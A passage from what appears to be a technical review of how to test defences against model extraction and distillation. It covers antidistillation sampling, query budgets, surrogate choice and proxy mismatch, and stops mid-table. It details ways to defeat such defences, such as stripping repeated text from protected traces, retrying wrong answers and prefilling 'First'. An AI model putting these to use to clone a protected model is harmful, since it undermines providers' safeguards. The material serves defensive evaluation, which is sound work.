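In Jiang's experiments, the answer-only defence lowered the target's own mathematics score from 78.4% to 12.6%. Jiang takes this as evidence that the defence works by destroying what users need. The size of the fall is puzzling because, by Jiang's description, the target writes its full answer first and a filter then removes the reasoning, which should leave a correct final answer correct. Perhaps the filter also deleted many of the answers, or left them in a form that the marking program could not read. If so, the surrogate was also trained on damaged answers, and its 31.4% is a poor estimate of what a surrogate trained on clean final answers would score.

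The same plot should include simpler defences. For a classifier, these include rounding the probabilities or returning only the label. For a language model, the provider can shorten answers, paraphrase them or raise the sampling temperature, which makes less likely words more frequent. Suppose an elaborate defence reduces accuracy for users by five points and lowers the clone's accuracy from 85% to 75%. If raising the temperature reduces accuracy for users by the same amount and lowers the clone's to 76%, the elaborate defence lowers the clone's accuracy by just one point more than the simple one.

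Some simple defences give little or no protection. Paraphrasing lowered the performance of Jiang's target model by 9% to 12% on programming tasks, apparently because the paraphraser broke some of the code, and gave no measurable protection. Cutting answers off at 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words) had very little effect on users, but it did very little to weaken the clone.

A provider might alter only the answers to suspicious requests, to spare legitimate customers. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) tested a defence that changes the style of a model's answers, applying it to 25%, 50%, 75% or all of the training set. Up to 50%, the clones did about as well as clones trained on unaltered answers. They did markedly worse only at 75% and above, and the effect was greater for smaller clones. Selective use of this defence would therefore work only if the provider could recognise most of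 a copyist's requests.

### Differences that could be chance

A test set is a sample of the questions the tester could have asked, and another sample would give a slightly different score. The typical size of this fluctuation is the standard error, which is √(p(1 − p)/n) for accuracy p on n questions. For 80% accuracy on 1,000 questions, it is about 1.26 percentage points. If two such clones' scores vary independently, the standard error of their difference is √2 times as large, or about 1.79 points, and the 95% margin is about 3.5 points either way. Halving the margin would take 4,000 questions.

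The stronger attacker's clone in the earlier example scored 82%, three points below the undefended clone. With 1,000 questions, that gap could easily be due to chance, and the share removed, estimated at 12%, could be anywhere from zero to about a quarter.

Jiang's mathematics test had 500 problems, which gives a margin of error of nearly six points at these scores. Every defended clone except the answer-only one scored within that margin of the undefended clone. On the 164 programming tasks, all nine defended clones scored within that test's margin of the undefended clone. Jiang reads the ups and downs under paraphrasing as noise, which is reasonable, but a test of this size could also miss a real loss of four points.

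Training also adds random variation. In Allouah and colleagues' results for PoE on MATH, the average over three runs was 9.00%, with a standard error of 2.86 points. The choice of 5,000 test problems accounts for only about 0.4 points. With just three runs, the 95% margin is roughly 12 points, because it is about 4.3 standard errors instead of the usual two. The fall from 15.17% to 9.00% could therefore be chance, even though the test set was large.

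Adding training runs reduces the uncertainty caused by variation between runs, but adding questions does not. Suppose scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. With 1,000 questions and one run in each arm, the 3.5-point margin of error grows to about 5.4 points. With five runs in each arm, it is about 4.0 points.

A paired comparison reduces the part of the error that comes from the questions. Both clones take the same test, and the questions that both get right or both get wrong reveal nothing about which is better. Let b be the number that only the clean clone gets right and c the number that only the protected clone gets right. The difference in accuracy is (b − c)/n, and its standard error is

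√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n.

Suppose that, on a test of 1,000 questions, only the clean clone is right on 80 (b) and only the defended model's clone is right on 50 (c). The clean clone is ahead by three points and the margin is 2.2 points, so the gap is larger than chance would normally produce. With the unpaired calculation, the margin would be 3.5 points and the gap would fall within it. Pairing helps because real clones tend to fail on the same hard questions. Here, exactly one clone is right on 130 questions, but if the clones were independent and each had 80% accuracy, that number would be about 320.

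### Why the strongest attack counts

Testers who try several attacks have to decide which result to report. Suppose three attackers use the protected answers to train clones that score 62%, 64% and 82%, with the baseline at 60% and the undefended clone at 85% as before. The average score is 69.3%, so the share removed is 63%. Against the strongest attacker alone, it is 12%. If the tester adds two weak attackers whose clones score 61%, the share removed based on the average rises to 76%, although the defence hasn't changed.

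*Towards Distillation-Resistant Large Language Models* (2026) reports its defence's effect on GSM8K as an average over distillation algorithms and student models. Accuracy dropped by an average of 8.79% for the stand-in students available to the defender, but only 4.52% for black-box students, which better represent a real attacker. Because these are averages, some combination of algorithm and student could still lose almost no accuracy.

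An average may be good enough for a company that wants to estimate its losses to many ordinary attackers. For safety, the relevant result is the best clone anyone managed to build. Someone who wants a dangerous capability needs only one method that works, perhaps one adapted to the defence, and can discard the failures. They can then copy the successful clone without querying the target again.

Choosing the best of many noisy results exaggerates the danger somewhat. If ten attacks were equally good and their errors independent, the top score on 1,000 questions would on average be almost two points too high. The tester can correct for this by repeating the winning attack with new training runs and scoring it on questions not used to select it.

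## How many queries and what kind of access should the simulated attacker have?

A defence that holds against an attacker with a thousand requests may fail against one with a million, or against one who can send something the tester ruled out. Libon and colleagues therefore describe an attacker by three things, written (Q, D, P). The query budget Q is the total number of requests the attacker may send to the target. The data budget D is the number of distinct prompts the attacker has available. The interface profile P describes what a user can send, what the provider does to the answer, and what the user gets back.

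In most earlier tests of defences that perturb outputs, the attacker sent each question only once, so Q and D both equalled the size of the question set. Nobody had chosen that size as an estimate of what a real attacker can do.

### Repeated prompts and new prompts

Suppose an attacker has 5,000 mathematics problems and can make 10,000 requests. After sending each problem once, the attacker can only repeat them. Because a language model's answers vary, a repeat may return a different solution, or a correct one where the first was wrong. With 10,000 problems, the attacker could send each one once, and with 20,000 would have to choose which half to leave out.

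An attacker can repeat a prompt with just one more request, but has to write or find a new prompt before sending it. Libon and colleagues note that good prompts are expensive to produce in large numbers.

Developers who openly train models on a stronger model's answers have measured the benefit of collecting several answers to the same question. In *OpenMMReasoner* (2025), using eight verified answers per question instead of one raised the average benchmark score from 50.5 to 55.2, although this also meant much more training data. *OpenThoughts* (2025) compared one, four and sixteen answers per question and chose sixteen for mathematics, science and code, even though four did slightly better in mathematics. *NaturalThoughts* (2025) concludes that variety in the reasoning traces matters more than variety in the questions. An attacker who runs out of new prompts can therefore still benefit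 from sending the same ones again, at least up to a point.

Repeating a query to an image classifier usually gives the attacker no new information, because the same image gets the same answer every time. Repeats become useful if the defence adds fresh random noise to each answer, since the attacker can then average out the noise.

Neither budget includes what the attacker does after receiving the answers. Deleting garbled passages, discarding bad answers and training several surrogates to keep the best one all count as free. Libon and colleagues justify this on the grounds that the provider governs access to the interface, while local computing depends only on the attacker's own resources. Training costs money, and some copyists will have little of it. But the provider can't make training more expensive, and a test that treats it as free is more likely to overestimate the attacker than to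 underestimate it.

### What the interface allows

Every interface accepts a prompt. Some also let the user write standing instructions, set the sampling temperature, continue a conversation over several turns, or supply the opening words of the model's answer (prefilling). The provider may then filter the answer, cut it short or replace the reasoning with a summary. The user may receive text alone or text with the probability of each word.

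Researchers often use "black-box" both for services that return only a label and for those that also return a gradient, which shows how small changes to the input would change the output. Oksuz and colleagues review an experiment in which a surrogate for recognising handwritten digits reached 95% accuracy after 10 gradient queries, compared with 1,000 queries that returned only labels. A budget of 1,000 queries could therefore be generous or tight, depending on the interface. The definition of a query can also be unclear. Some explanations require the provider to run the model many times for a single request, so testers should state whether they count requests or runs.

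Interfaces also change. DeepSeek offers prefilling, but Anthropic removed it starting with Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A provider needs to retest a defence after adding a feature to the interface.

### How antidistillation sampling works

Libon and colleagues used antidistillation sampling (ADS) to find out how much these choices matter. Savani, Trockman and colleagues introduced this defence in *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025), along with a way to estimate which words would harm a surrogate.

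The defender doesn't know which surrogate the attacker will train, so it makes this estimate with its small stand-in model, the proxy, whose weights are θ. The defender also chooses a set of worked problems and a loss ℓ(θ), which is high when the proxy predicts the solutions poorly.

Now suppose the target is about to write its next token, and x is one of the candidates. An attacker who trains on x adjusts the surrogate so that x becomes more likely. For the proxy, one small training step of size η would give the new weights

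θ⁺ = θ + η ∇log p(x; θ),

where p(x; θ) is the probability that the proxy gives to x after the text so far. The harm done by this step is

Δ(x) = ℓ(θ⁺) − ℓ(θ).

If Δ(x) is positive, training on x makes the proxy worse at the problems.

Calculating this directly would be hopelessly slow. The defender would need a training step, and then a new measurement of the loss on all the problems, for every token in the vocabulary at every position in the answer. Savani and colleagues found a shortcut. For very small steps, Δ(x)/η approaches the inner product of two gradients, ∇ℓ(θ) and ∇log p(x; θ), and an inner product is the same in either order. So instead of training on each token and measuring how much worse the proxy gets, the defender can make the proxy slightly worse once and look at which tokens it then prefers. With g = ∇ℓ(θ) and a tiny number ε, the estimate is

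Δ̂(x) = [log p(x; θ + εg) − log p(x; θ)] / ε.

The defender computes g once and stores the original proxy and the worsened copy. Each new token then needs only one run of each, which gives the estimates for the whole vocabulary.

Finally, the target draws its next token with probability proportional to

exp( log p_T(x)/τ + λΔ̂(x) ),

where p_T is the target's own probability, τ is the sampling temperature and λ is the strength of the defence.

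ADS has most of its effect where the target spreads probability across several tokens. Suppose τ is 1 and the target gives one token a probability of 60%, a second 30%, and all others 10% together. Only the second is harmful, with λΔ̂ = 1. ADS multiplies its weight by e, about 2.72, and after rescaling it becomes the most likely token, at 54%. If the target had instead given the first token 98% and the second 1%, the same multiplication would raise the harmful token only to 2.7%.

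The defence estimates which tokens harm the proxy, so it protects against other surrogates only if the same tokens harm them too. To test this, Savani and colleagues used models from different families. The target was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the proxy was Qwen2.5-3B and the surrogate was Llama-3.2-3B. They compared ADS with raising the sampling temperature, which also makes the traces worse. Raising the temperature enough to push the surrogate's accuracy below its level before training on the traces reduced the target's own accuracy to 20%. With ADS, the target kept 70% accuracy when the surrogate's accuracy fell below that level.

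### Testing ADS against stronger attackers

Libon and colleagues kept the three models and the training procedure and changed only the attacker, which had 5,231 problems to work with, 70% of the GSM8K training questions. They focused on five strengths of ADS, from λ = 0.0553 to 0.107, where the target still solves at least 70% of the problems, because few customers would accept a lower rate. To score a surrogate, they let it write its reasoning and then added a prompt that forced it to state a final answer.

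ADS looks strong against the original attacker, who trains on the text unchanged. When ADS lowers the target's accuracy by about 20 percentage points, the surrogate's accuracy falls by about 40%, to below that of the untrained model. Raising the temperature enough to lower the target's accuracy by the same 20 points hardly affects the surrogate.

ADS text is often visibly damaged. Irrelevant words appear at the start of the reasoning and between paragraphs, and some answers repeat themselves until they reach the length limit. In one trace, the target correctly works out how many minutes a man spends on his dog and then writes "xD" again and again. Libon and colleagues ran a simple script that removes repeated characters, lines and phrases from all the answers before training. This needs no extra requests and no knowledge of how ADS works. After this cleaning, the surrogate outperformed the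 untrained model at all five strengths, so traces that had seemed harmful to train on were worth collecting.

Of the other cleaning methods they tried, the most effective combined the script with GPT-4o mini, a separate language model that marked noisy tokens for deletion but could not add text. With this cleaning, the surrogate lost only about as much accuracy as the target did. Discarding answers with wrong results helped only slightly, and a filter that removed improbable tokens made the surrogates worse. A tester who had tried only that filter might have concluded that cleaning doesn't help.

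Libon and colleagues next let the attacker repeat a question if the answer was wrong, still with a total of 5,231 requests. This brought almost no further gain. Each retry used a request that could have gone to a new question, so the attacker collected more correct traces but covered fewer problems.

More requests removed this conflict. The attacker now had up to four times as many requests as problems, or 20,924, and could retry a wrongly answered question twice before moving on. Accuracy rose steadily with the budget. At the three weakest settings of the defence, two requests per problem were enough to bring the surrogate almost back to the level it reaches with ordinary sampling. Extra requests made almost no difference when the defence was off, so they were undoing the defence and not just making every clone better.

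These retries depend on the attacker being able to tell when an answer is wrong. On GSM8K this is easy, since the dataset includes the correct answers, and for programming tasks an attacker can often run the code. For legal advice or essays there may be no such check, and extra requests might then recover less.

Libon and colleagues also suggest a way to choose Q without guessing the attacker's wealth. A defence that makes the target wrong more often forces honest customers to ask again, and an attacker can be expected to make at least as many attempts. Their "matched-utility budget" is D multiplied by the average number of attempts needed for a correct answer. For example, suppose the defended target solves half of the problems 95% of the time and the other half 45% of the time. Its accuracy is 70%, and the average number of attempts is (1/0.95 + 1/0.45)/2, or about 1.6, so a D of 5,231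 problems would justify about 8,600 requests. Libon and colleagues estimate that this budget brings the surrogate close to full recovery at the higher strengths of ADS, where customers need the most retries. They interpolated this estimate from the budgets they had tested and did not train surrogates at the matched-utility budget itself. The method also relies on customers noticing wrong answers, which is doubtful when they ask because they don't know the answer.

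Finally, Libon and colleagues changed the interface to let the attacker prefill one token, the word "First", at the start of every answer. This raised the surrogate's accuracy by about five percentage points at every query budget, and with the larger budgets accuracy recovered almost completely at all five strengths. The likely reason, as in the two-token example above, is that an answer beginning with "First" tends to continue in an orderly way, so the target is more certain of its later words and ADS can change fewer of them. Libon and colleagues confirmed this by measuring the target's uncertainty with and without the prefill.

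They tested one defence on one kind of problem with one surrogate, and they did not look for the strongest possible attack. Even so, the same defence at the same strength could look excellent or nearly useless depending on (Q, D, P).

### Test budgets and reported campaigns

The budgets in these experiments are small compared with what AI companies say they have seen. Anthropic alleged in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that three Chinese developers used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed over 150,000 of these exchanges to DeepSeek, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 13 million to MiniMax. Fortune (2026) reported these figures as the company's allegations.

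Anthropic made a larger allegation in June. In a letter seen by Reuters, it accused Alibaba of generating more than 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June (Freifeld, 2026, *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*). Anthropic sent the letter to Senators Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren on 10 June and alleged that almost 25,000 accounts were involved, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*. This would average about 640,000 exchanges a day over the 45 days.

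All of these numbers come from Anthropic, which uses them to argue for export controls and has an interest in how the cases are seen. They count exchanges, so they are better evidence about Q than about D. The number of distinct prompts could be much smaller, since Anthropic describes receiving variations of the same prompt tens of thousands of times.

But even if the true figures were a tenth of those alleged, most test budgets would still be far smaller. The largest budget Liu and colleagues tried was 10,000 queries, and the alleged total of 16 million is 1,600 times that. DeepSeek's alleged share, by far the smallest of the three, is about 29 times the original budget for ADS and seven times the largest budget in the re-test.

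Researchers have some good reasons to use fewer queries than the alleged campaigns did, but those reasons don't make their results apply to a large campaign. The alleged campaigns targeted broad skills such as programming and the use of software tools, and an attacker who only wants school arithmetic presumably needs fewer answers. Generating millions of long answers is also beyond most research budgets.

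A limit on each account does not give a realistic value for Q either. In the attacks Anthropic described in February, accounts averaged only about 670 exchanges each, and one reseller allegedly ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. A tester who sets Q at one customer's quota assumes that the provider can recognise when thousands of accounts are working together.

### Plotting quality against queries

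Testers can train surrogates at several query budgets, with and without the defence, and plot clone quality against the number of queries. Oksuz and colleagues recommend plotting such a curve for extraction attacks and comparing how many queries two attacks need to reach the same fidelity.

In one of the studies they review, an attack that used gradient explanations from an image classifier produced a surrogate with 81.13% accuracy after 2.5 million queries. A comparable attack without explanations needed 20 million queries to reach the same accuracy, by which point the attack with explanations had reached 91.61%. Withholding the explanations therefore lowered the surrogate's accuracy by about 10 percentage points at 20 million queries and multiplied the number of queries needed to reach 81% accuracy by eight.

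This second figure is the query multiplier. Let N(q) be the smallest number of queries with which an attacker gets a clone of quality q. Then

m(q) = N_protected(q) / N_clean(q).

Using the smallest number of queries matters because more queries do not always improve a clone, as Liu and colleagues found, and an attacker can stop early. The multiplier is often more useful to a provider than a difference in accuracy because the provider can compare it with prices, rate limits and the time a campaign would take.

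A hypothetical attacker starts with a model that scores 60%. Without a defence, the first 1,000 queries bring no improvement, each doubling after that adds five points, and the clone levels off at 85% after 32,000 queries. The provider is choosing between two defences. The first makes each answer a quarter as useful for training, so the attacker needs four times as many queries to reach the same score. The second has the same effect at first, but it also removes something the clone can't learn any other way, so no clone scores above 75%.

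| Queries | No defence | Delaying defence | Capping defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 70% | 60% | 60% |
| 32,000 | 85% | 75% | 75% |
| 128,000 | 85% | 85% | 75% |

A tester who stops at 4,000 queries finds that both defended clones are no better than the starting model. By the measure R from the last section, both defences have removed 100% of the attacker's gain, and the tester might well report that they prevent extraction. At 32,000 queries, R is 40% for both. The two defences differ in R only at 128,000 queries, when it is zero for the delaying defence and still 40% for the capping one. The delaying defence has a multiplier of four throughout, so a tester with a small query budget would mistake a delay for prevention. The capping defence also has a multiplier of four for clones up to 75%, but its multiplier for a clone of 80% is infinite.

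Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Caliber*, measured how many extra queries an attacker needs to overcome a defence that adds random noise to the scores an image classifier returns to suspicious accounts. They set the noise so that the target's accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, fell from 64.0% to about 47%. The attacker had 25,000 images. With one query per image, the clone reached 50.0% accuracy, compared with 60.5% without the defence. With 2, 4, 8 and 16 queries per image, averaging the answers raised the clone's accuracy to 54.3%, 56.9%, 59.2% and 60.4%. Wang and colleagues conclude that an attacker needs about 16 times as many queries to get an almost undamaged clone, and four to eight times as many to get a usable one.

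Averaging works here because the noise is new each time. If each answer has noise with variance σ², the average of M answers has noise with variance σ²/M, and Wang and colleagues prove that no other way of combining M answers about one image has a lower worst-case error. They then changed the defence so that the same image always gets the same noise. Sixteen queries per image now gave a clone with 50.3% accuracy, no better than one query. The attacker would need slightly different versions of each image, so the limit is now the data budget rather than the query budget, which the number of queries alone would not show.

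The multiplier also depends on the interface. When the target returned only labels and noise flipped some of them, one query per image gave a clone with 44.9% accuracy. Using 64 queries per image and taking a majority vote on the label raised accuracy only to 56.0%, still below the 60.5% reached without the defence. This version of the defence also gives more wrong labels to any customer who receives altered answers.

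A measured query multiplier holds only for the attacker it was measured on. Wang and colleagues' proof covers recovering the answer for one image, while a surrogate learns from many images at once and may need fewer repeats. They say that finding a lower limit on the queries needed for extraction as a whole is an open problem, and they describe their defence as raising the attacker's costs, not as denying access. With a sixteenfold increase, querying 25,000 images would take 400,000 requests, or about 15 hours at the rate alleged against Alibaba.

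Few testers can extend a curve to millions of queries, but they can check its slope where it ends. If the protected clone is still improving at the largest query budget they tried, the result can show that the defence delays extraction, but not that it prevents it. A flat end is better evidence of prevention, provided the attacker hasn't run out of distinct prompts. To check this, the tester can repeat the last point with the same number of queries but twice as many distinct prompts. If quality rises, the shortage of prompts was holding the clone back, and less of the flattening was due to the defence.

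## Which surrogate should be trained, and by which method?

The tester should train the best surrogate the assumed attacker could obtain, using the best method that attacker could plausibly know. Two attackers with identical queries and answers can end up with very different clones if one starts from a better model or trains it more skilfully. If the defender tuned the defence on one model, the tester should also train surrogates that don't resemble that model.

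### What makes a clone better

Early papers disagreed about the choice of surrogate. Several recommended the target's own architecture (its layout of layers and connections) or one at least as complex. Liang, Li and colleagues checked this advice in *Model Extraction Attacks Revisited* (2023), using commercial services that recognised facial expressions or classified the sentiment of text. They couldn't see the models behind the services, so they tried different surrogates and measured the fidelity of each.

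In attacks on Amazon's facial expression service, four networks from the ResNet family, a common type of image classifier, scored within 0.6 percentage points of each other despite differences in depth or width. AlexNet, a design from 2012, did much worse. ViT, a newer and larger design, also did much worse, which Liang and colleagues attribute to the limited amount of data.

Pretraining means training a model on a large general collection before adapting it to the task. It made little difference for faces but a large one for text. The language model XLNet agreed with Amazon's sentiment service on 84.5% of film reviews when it was pretrained, and on 36.4% when it started from random weights. Someone who tested only the version without pretraining might have concluded that the service was hard to copy.

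The optimiser, the rule that turns a model's errors into changes to its weights, also affected fidelity. With RoBERTa, another language model, fidelity to the Amazon service was 42.9% using plain gradient descent, 74.6% using the popular Adam and 81.2% using the newer Lion. An attacker can therefore gain 38 points by changing one line of a training script, although the lowest score may partly reflect poor tuning, because Liang and colleagues took the settings for each optimiser from an earlier paper.

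In their review, Oliynyk and colleagues describe pretrained models as a part of the attacker's knowledge that earlier work had overlooked. Three of the same researchers, Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, ran the most systematic experiment on the choice of surrogate and training method in *Attackers Can Do Better* (2025). They trained 180 surrogates against each of three targets, varying the surrogate's architecture, the source of its training images, the query budget and the way of choosing queries. The targets all classified the small CIFAR-10 photographs and returned only a label, but they differed in architecture, accuracy and whether they had been pretrained.

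The following accuracies are for surrogates of a target that was 93.61% accurate, when the attacker had images from the target's own dataset.

| Surrogate | 1,000 queries | 5,000 | 10,000 | 45,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleNet, random start | 50.41% | 72.28% | 79.55% | 90.45% |
| ResNet-18, pretrained | 82.31% | 89.11% | 92.01% | 95.29% |
| ResNet-34, pretrained | 79.35% | 88.54% | 91.91% | 96.67% |

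With 1,000 queries, the best and worst surrogates are 32 points apart. The results can't show how much of this gap comes from pretraining, because SimpleNet also has a different and much smaller architecture. The two ResNets are easier to compare because both were pretrained on the same images and they differ mainly in size. They are never more than three points apart, and the smaller one does slightly better up to 10,000 queries, even though the target is a ResNet-34. Oliynyk and colleagues conclude that an attacker should fit the architecture to the amount and difficulty of the data and doesn't need to match the target's architecture.

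At 45,000 queries, both ResNets are more accurate than the target they copied, presumably because pretraining gave them knowledge that the target's labels don't contain. Pretraining therefore also raises the no-target baseline, so the tester has to measure that baseline again for every starting model.

The source of the images mattered almost as much. With 45,000 queries, ResNet-18 reached 95.29% accuracy using the target's own kind of data, 89.43% using a more varied collection of similar photographs, and 77.10% using images from an image generator. Cleverer ways of choosing queries had smaller effects, which ranged from a loss of 3.6 points to a gain of 5.4 for ResNet-18 on the generated images.

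Attackers with poor data may also misjudge their own clones. One ResNet-18 surrogate scored 97.7% on held-out generated pictures but 73.8% on real photographs. An attacker would use the first score to tune the training, so a tester who tunes on the real photographs gives the simulated attacker information that a real attacker might not have.

The choice of surrogate can change how much safer one target looks than another. SimpleNet, trained on 45,000 generated pictures, reached about 68% fidelity to each of the two targets that had started from random weights but only 51% to the pretrained target, so pretraining appeared to protect the target by 17 points. With ResNet-18 as the surrogate, fidelity was 79% and 77% for the first two targets and 74% for the pretrained one, so most of the apparent protection disappeared.

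### Why weak surrogates flatter a defence

The clean arm of a two-arm experiment shows when a clone is poor only because the surrogate is weak. But a weak surrogate can also exaggerate the difference between the arms.

Suppose a defence makes four out of five answers worthless, and the attacker can recognise and discard them. Then 5,000 queries are worth only 1,000. By the figures in the table, this defence would cost a SimpleNet attacker almost 22 points and a ResNet-18 attacker less than seven. The defence is the same in both cases. The pretrained surrogate loses less because it needs less from the target in the first place. (Defences for language models can show the same pattern: the style-changing defence in *Antidistillation is Cheap* hurt smaller clones more.)

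An untuned attack can make a defence look weaker than it is, as well as stronger. If the surrogate is so poorly trained that it learns almost nothing from clean answers, protected answers can't make it much worse, and the defence will look useless.

When the surrogate starts from a very capable model, a defence can have little measurable effect, as in Jiang's experiments. This isn't a reason to choose a weaker model if the attacker could download the capable one. Such an attacker has little to gain from the target, so the small effect is the correct result.

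The two arms are supposed to differ only in the answers, but a learning rate chosen on clean answers may suit protected answers badly, which would make the defence look more effective than it is. It is fairer to use the same tuning procedure and number of attempts in both arms, and let each arm keep its own best settings.

Oliynyk and colleagues also ran their surrogates against two defences that changed about 1% of the target's labels. In most cases the clone's performance fell by no more than 1%. They conclude that no current defence of this kind can protect a classifier that returns only labels. Their evidence doesn't support a conclusion that broad, because they left out defences that change more labels, arguing that customers wouldn't accept the errors.

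### The proxy problem

Many defences use their own surrogate. Antidistillation sampling (ADS) and Product-of-Experts rely on a proxy, a small model that stands in for the attacker's. *ADS-C* (2026) extends ADS to classifiers, using a hidden proxy to decide how to distort the probabilities returned for each query. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) uses a proxy only while training an add-on to the target, so the finished model can generate protected answers without the proxy.

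If the tester then trains a surrogate that resembles the proxy, the defence is playing at home. The ADS formula shows how large this advantage can be. Let h_P(x) be the harm that a small training step on token x does to the proxy, and h_S(x) the harm it does to the attacker's surrogate. ADS multiplies the target's probability for x by exp(λh_P(x)) and rescales. For a small strength λ, the extra harm that the surrogate can expect from the next token is approximately

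λ · Cov(h_P, h_S) = λρσ_Pσ_S,

where σ_P and σ_S measure how much the harm varies between the tokens the target might write, and ρ is the correlation between the harm to the proxy and the harm to the surrogate. If the surrogate is the proxy, ρ is 1. If ρ is 0.3 and the spreads are the same, the surrogate suffers only 30% as much. If ρ is negative, the defence improves the attacker's training data. The formula covers only one small step, and ρ will change as the surrogate learns, but there is no general reason to expect a value close to 1 for an unrelated model.

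ADS also makes it convenient to choose a proxy from the target's own family. It adds the proxy's score for each token to the target's, so the two models need a common vocabulary. In the original experiments, both were Qwen models. The defence then has an advantage against an attacker who also starts from Qwen, because the attacker's model resembles the proxy.

Savani and colleagues concluded from their success against a Llama surrogate that ADS can generalise across architectures. Their result supports that claim, but a test with one proxy and one surrogate doesn't show how often ADS will generalise, or how much of its effect is lost when it does.

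In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the target, proxy and surrogate in the ADS experiments all come from the Qwen2.5 family. ADS should be strong within a single family, so this is a reasonable way to test whether further training can undo the defence, but it would be a poor way to show that ADS works. Jiang, whose target and surrogate were both Qwen models, warns that results might differ across families.

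Changing the proxy can also change the strength of the defence. Allouah and colleagues replaced the 3-billion-parameter Qwen proxy with a model half its size and kept the same target and surrogate. At the old setting of λ = 0.052, the target's accuracy on school mathematics fell to 21.42%, and they had to lower λ to 0.027 to bring it back to 81.56%. A value of λ therefore means little unless the proxy is specified, and a tester who changes the proxy should compare defences at equal target accuracy.

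Hartman, Choraria and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, argue that a defence should not depend on a guess about the attacker's model. They write the problem as

max over D, min over A, of loss(A(D)),

where D is the set of protected answers the provider releases and A is any training procedure available to the attacker. The defender wants answers from which even the best procedure produces a bad clone. Tuning against a proxy replaces the whole minimum with a single A.

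Hartman and colleagues' own defence has no proxy. It uses the target's internal attention to find the sentences that later parts of a reasoning trace draw on most, and deletes some of them after the target has finished writing. Some evidence suggests that these sentences matter to other models too. When a Llama model and the target each ranked the sentences of the target's mathematical reasoning, the rank correlation was 0.70 before the Llama model was trained on the traces and 0.78 afterwards. Hartman and colleagues report that the deletions consistently hinder surrogates from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, though none of the four they list has more than about 3 billion parameters.

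The style-changing defence in *Antidistillation is Cheap* also works without a proxy, and the paper reports weaker clones across model families. Doing without a proxy removes one reason a defence might work better against the surrogates used to test it than against others, but perhaps not the only one. Researchers who try many versions of a defence on the same few surrogates and publish the best one have also tuned it to those surrogates.

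### Testing on unlike surrogates

A test for this problem should include a surrogate identical to the proxy and others that differ from it. Suppose ADS lowers the identical surrogate's score by 20 points and an unrelated model's by six. The 20-point drop shows that the defence works as designed, and the six-point drop is closer to what a provider can expect. If the tester reports only the six-point drop, a reader can't tell whether the defence is weak in general or transfers badly.

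At least one surrogate should come from a family unrelated to both the target and the proxy, and have a different vocabulary. The surrogates should range in size from smaller than the proxy to the largest model the assumed attacker could afford to train. They should also have different starting points, because a base model, which has only learned to continue text, can improve much more by training on the target's answers than a model whose developer has already taught it to follow instructions or to reason.

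The tester has to score each surrogate before training and give it its own clean arm. Otherwise a model that was already good at mathematics will look like a successful clone. Pretraining data can mislead in a similar way. In one earlier study that Oliynyk and colleagues discuss, the pretraining images overlapped with the target's training data, so the attacker had already seen some of the data that was supposed to be protected.

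The defender should fix the proxy and the strength setting before seeing any results. Ideally, somebody else chooses the surrogates and keeps at least one secret until the defender has done so. As with attacks, a safety claim should rest on the result from the surrogate that copied best.

### Six attacks under the same conditions

Training methods are hard to compare across papers that use different models and data, so Liu and colleagues built a benchmark to remove these differences. They drew queries from a pool of 100,000 prompts, 80% of them from real chatbot conversations and the rest from eleven public datasets. Attacks that use a fixed list took prompts from the start of the same ordered list at every budget, so the set of 1,000 contains the set of 100. Where the method allowed, these attacks also got the same recorded answers. QEDKS and Model Leeching construct their own queries within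 the same budget. The benchmark also tests query detectors, watermarks and attackers who rewrite the answers.

Model Leeching strips each response down to the answer text before training. LoRD has the surrogate write candidate answers and trains it on comparisons between them, guided by the target's response. GAD trains the surrogate against a second model that is trained to distinguish the surrogate's answers from the target's. SODA starts from a clone that SeqKD has already trained.

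In the attack experiments, the target was Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and every surrogate started as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The standard budget was 1,000 queries. Accuracy is the average over six public tests, and fidelity is the BERTScore similarity to the target's answers on 3,000 other prompts. BERTScore usually gives even unrelated text a score well above zero, so Liu and colleagues rescaled it to put such text around zero. Each cell below gives accuracy, then fidelity.

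| Attack | 100 queries | 1,000 queries | 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | 60.70%; 0.343 | 61.10%; 0.337 | 60.54%; 0.139 |
| Model Leeching | 61.68%; 0.337 | 61.05%; 0.073 | 56.30%; −0.009 |
| SODA | 60.86%; 0.344 | 61.12%; 0.338 | 61.44%; 0.159 |
| QEDKS | 59.88%; 0.350 | 59.10%; 0.349 | 57.69%; 0.350 |
| LoRD | not run | 57.41%; 0.289 | not run |
| GAD | not run | 55.80%; 0.148 | not run |

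At 1,000 queries, SeqKD and Model Leeching are almost tied on accuracy, at 61.10% and 61.05%, but their similarity scores are 0.337 and 0.073. Liu and colleagues attribute this to Model Leeching's training data, which keep the target's solutions but not its writing style. The averages also hide differences between tasks. GAD has the lowest average but the best score on school mathematics, 86.05%, and it scores only 35.10% on a broad multiple-choice exam.

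The accuracies barely change between 100 and 1,000 queries, and a hundred times as many queries brings at most a small gain. This suggests that the surrogates could do most of these tasks before the first query. Liu and colleagues don't report the untrained model's score, so readers can't tell how much any attack extracted. The ranking of the methods may partly reflect how much each one damages an already good model.

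The fall in similarity at 10,000 queries also looks more like a training problem than a limit on extraction. SeqKD's surrogate had begun to repeat itself, and the share of four-word sequences that were repeats within an answer rose from 12% to 46%. Liu and colleagues used the final version of every surrogate and did not tune the added weights for each budget. A real attacker who saw the repetition would presumably stop training earlier or change the settings.

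### What the defence figures can support

For the defence experiments, Liu and colleagues switched to Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the target and the base version of Qwen2.5-7B as the surrogate, again with 1,000 queries. They ran three of the attacks against ADS, DOGe and Trace Rewriting. The first row below gives each clone's accuracy and similarity without a defence. The other rows show how much each defence changed those values, with accuracy in percentage points.

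| Defence | QEDKS | SeqKD | SODA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.34%; 0.142 | 57.62%; −0.019 | 57.68%; 0.043 |
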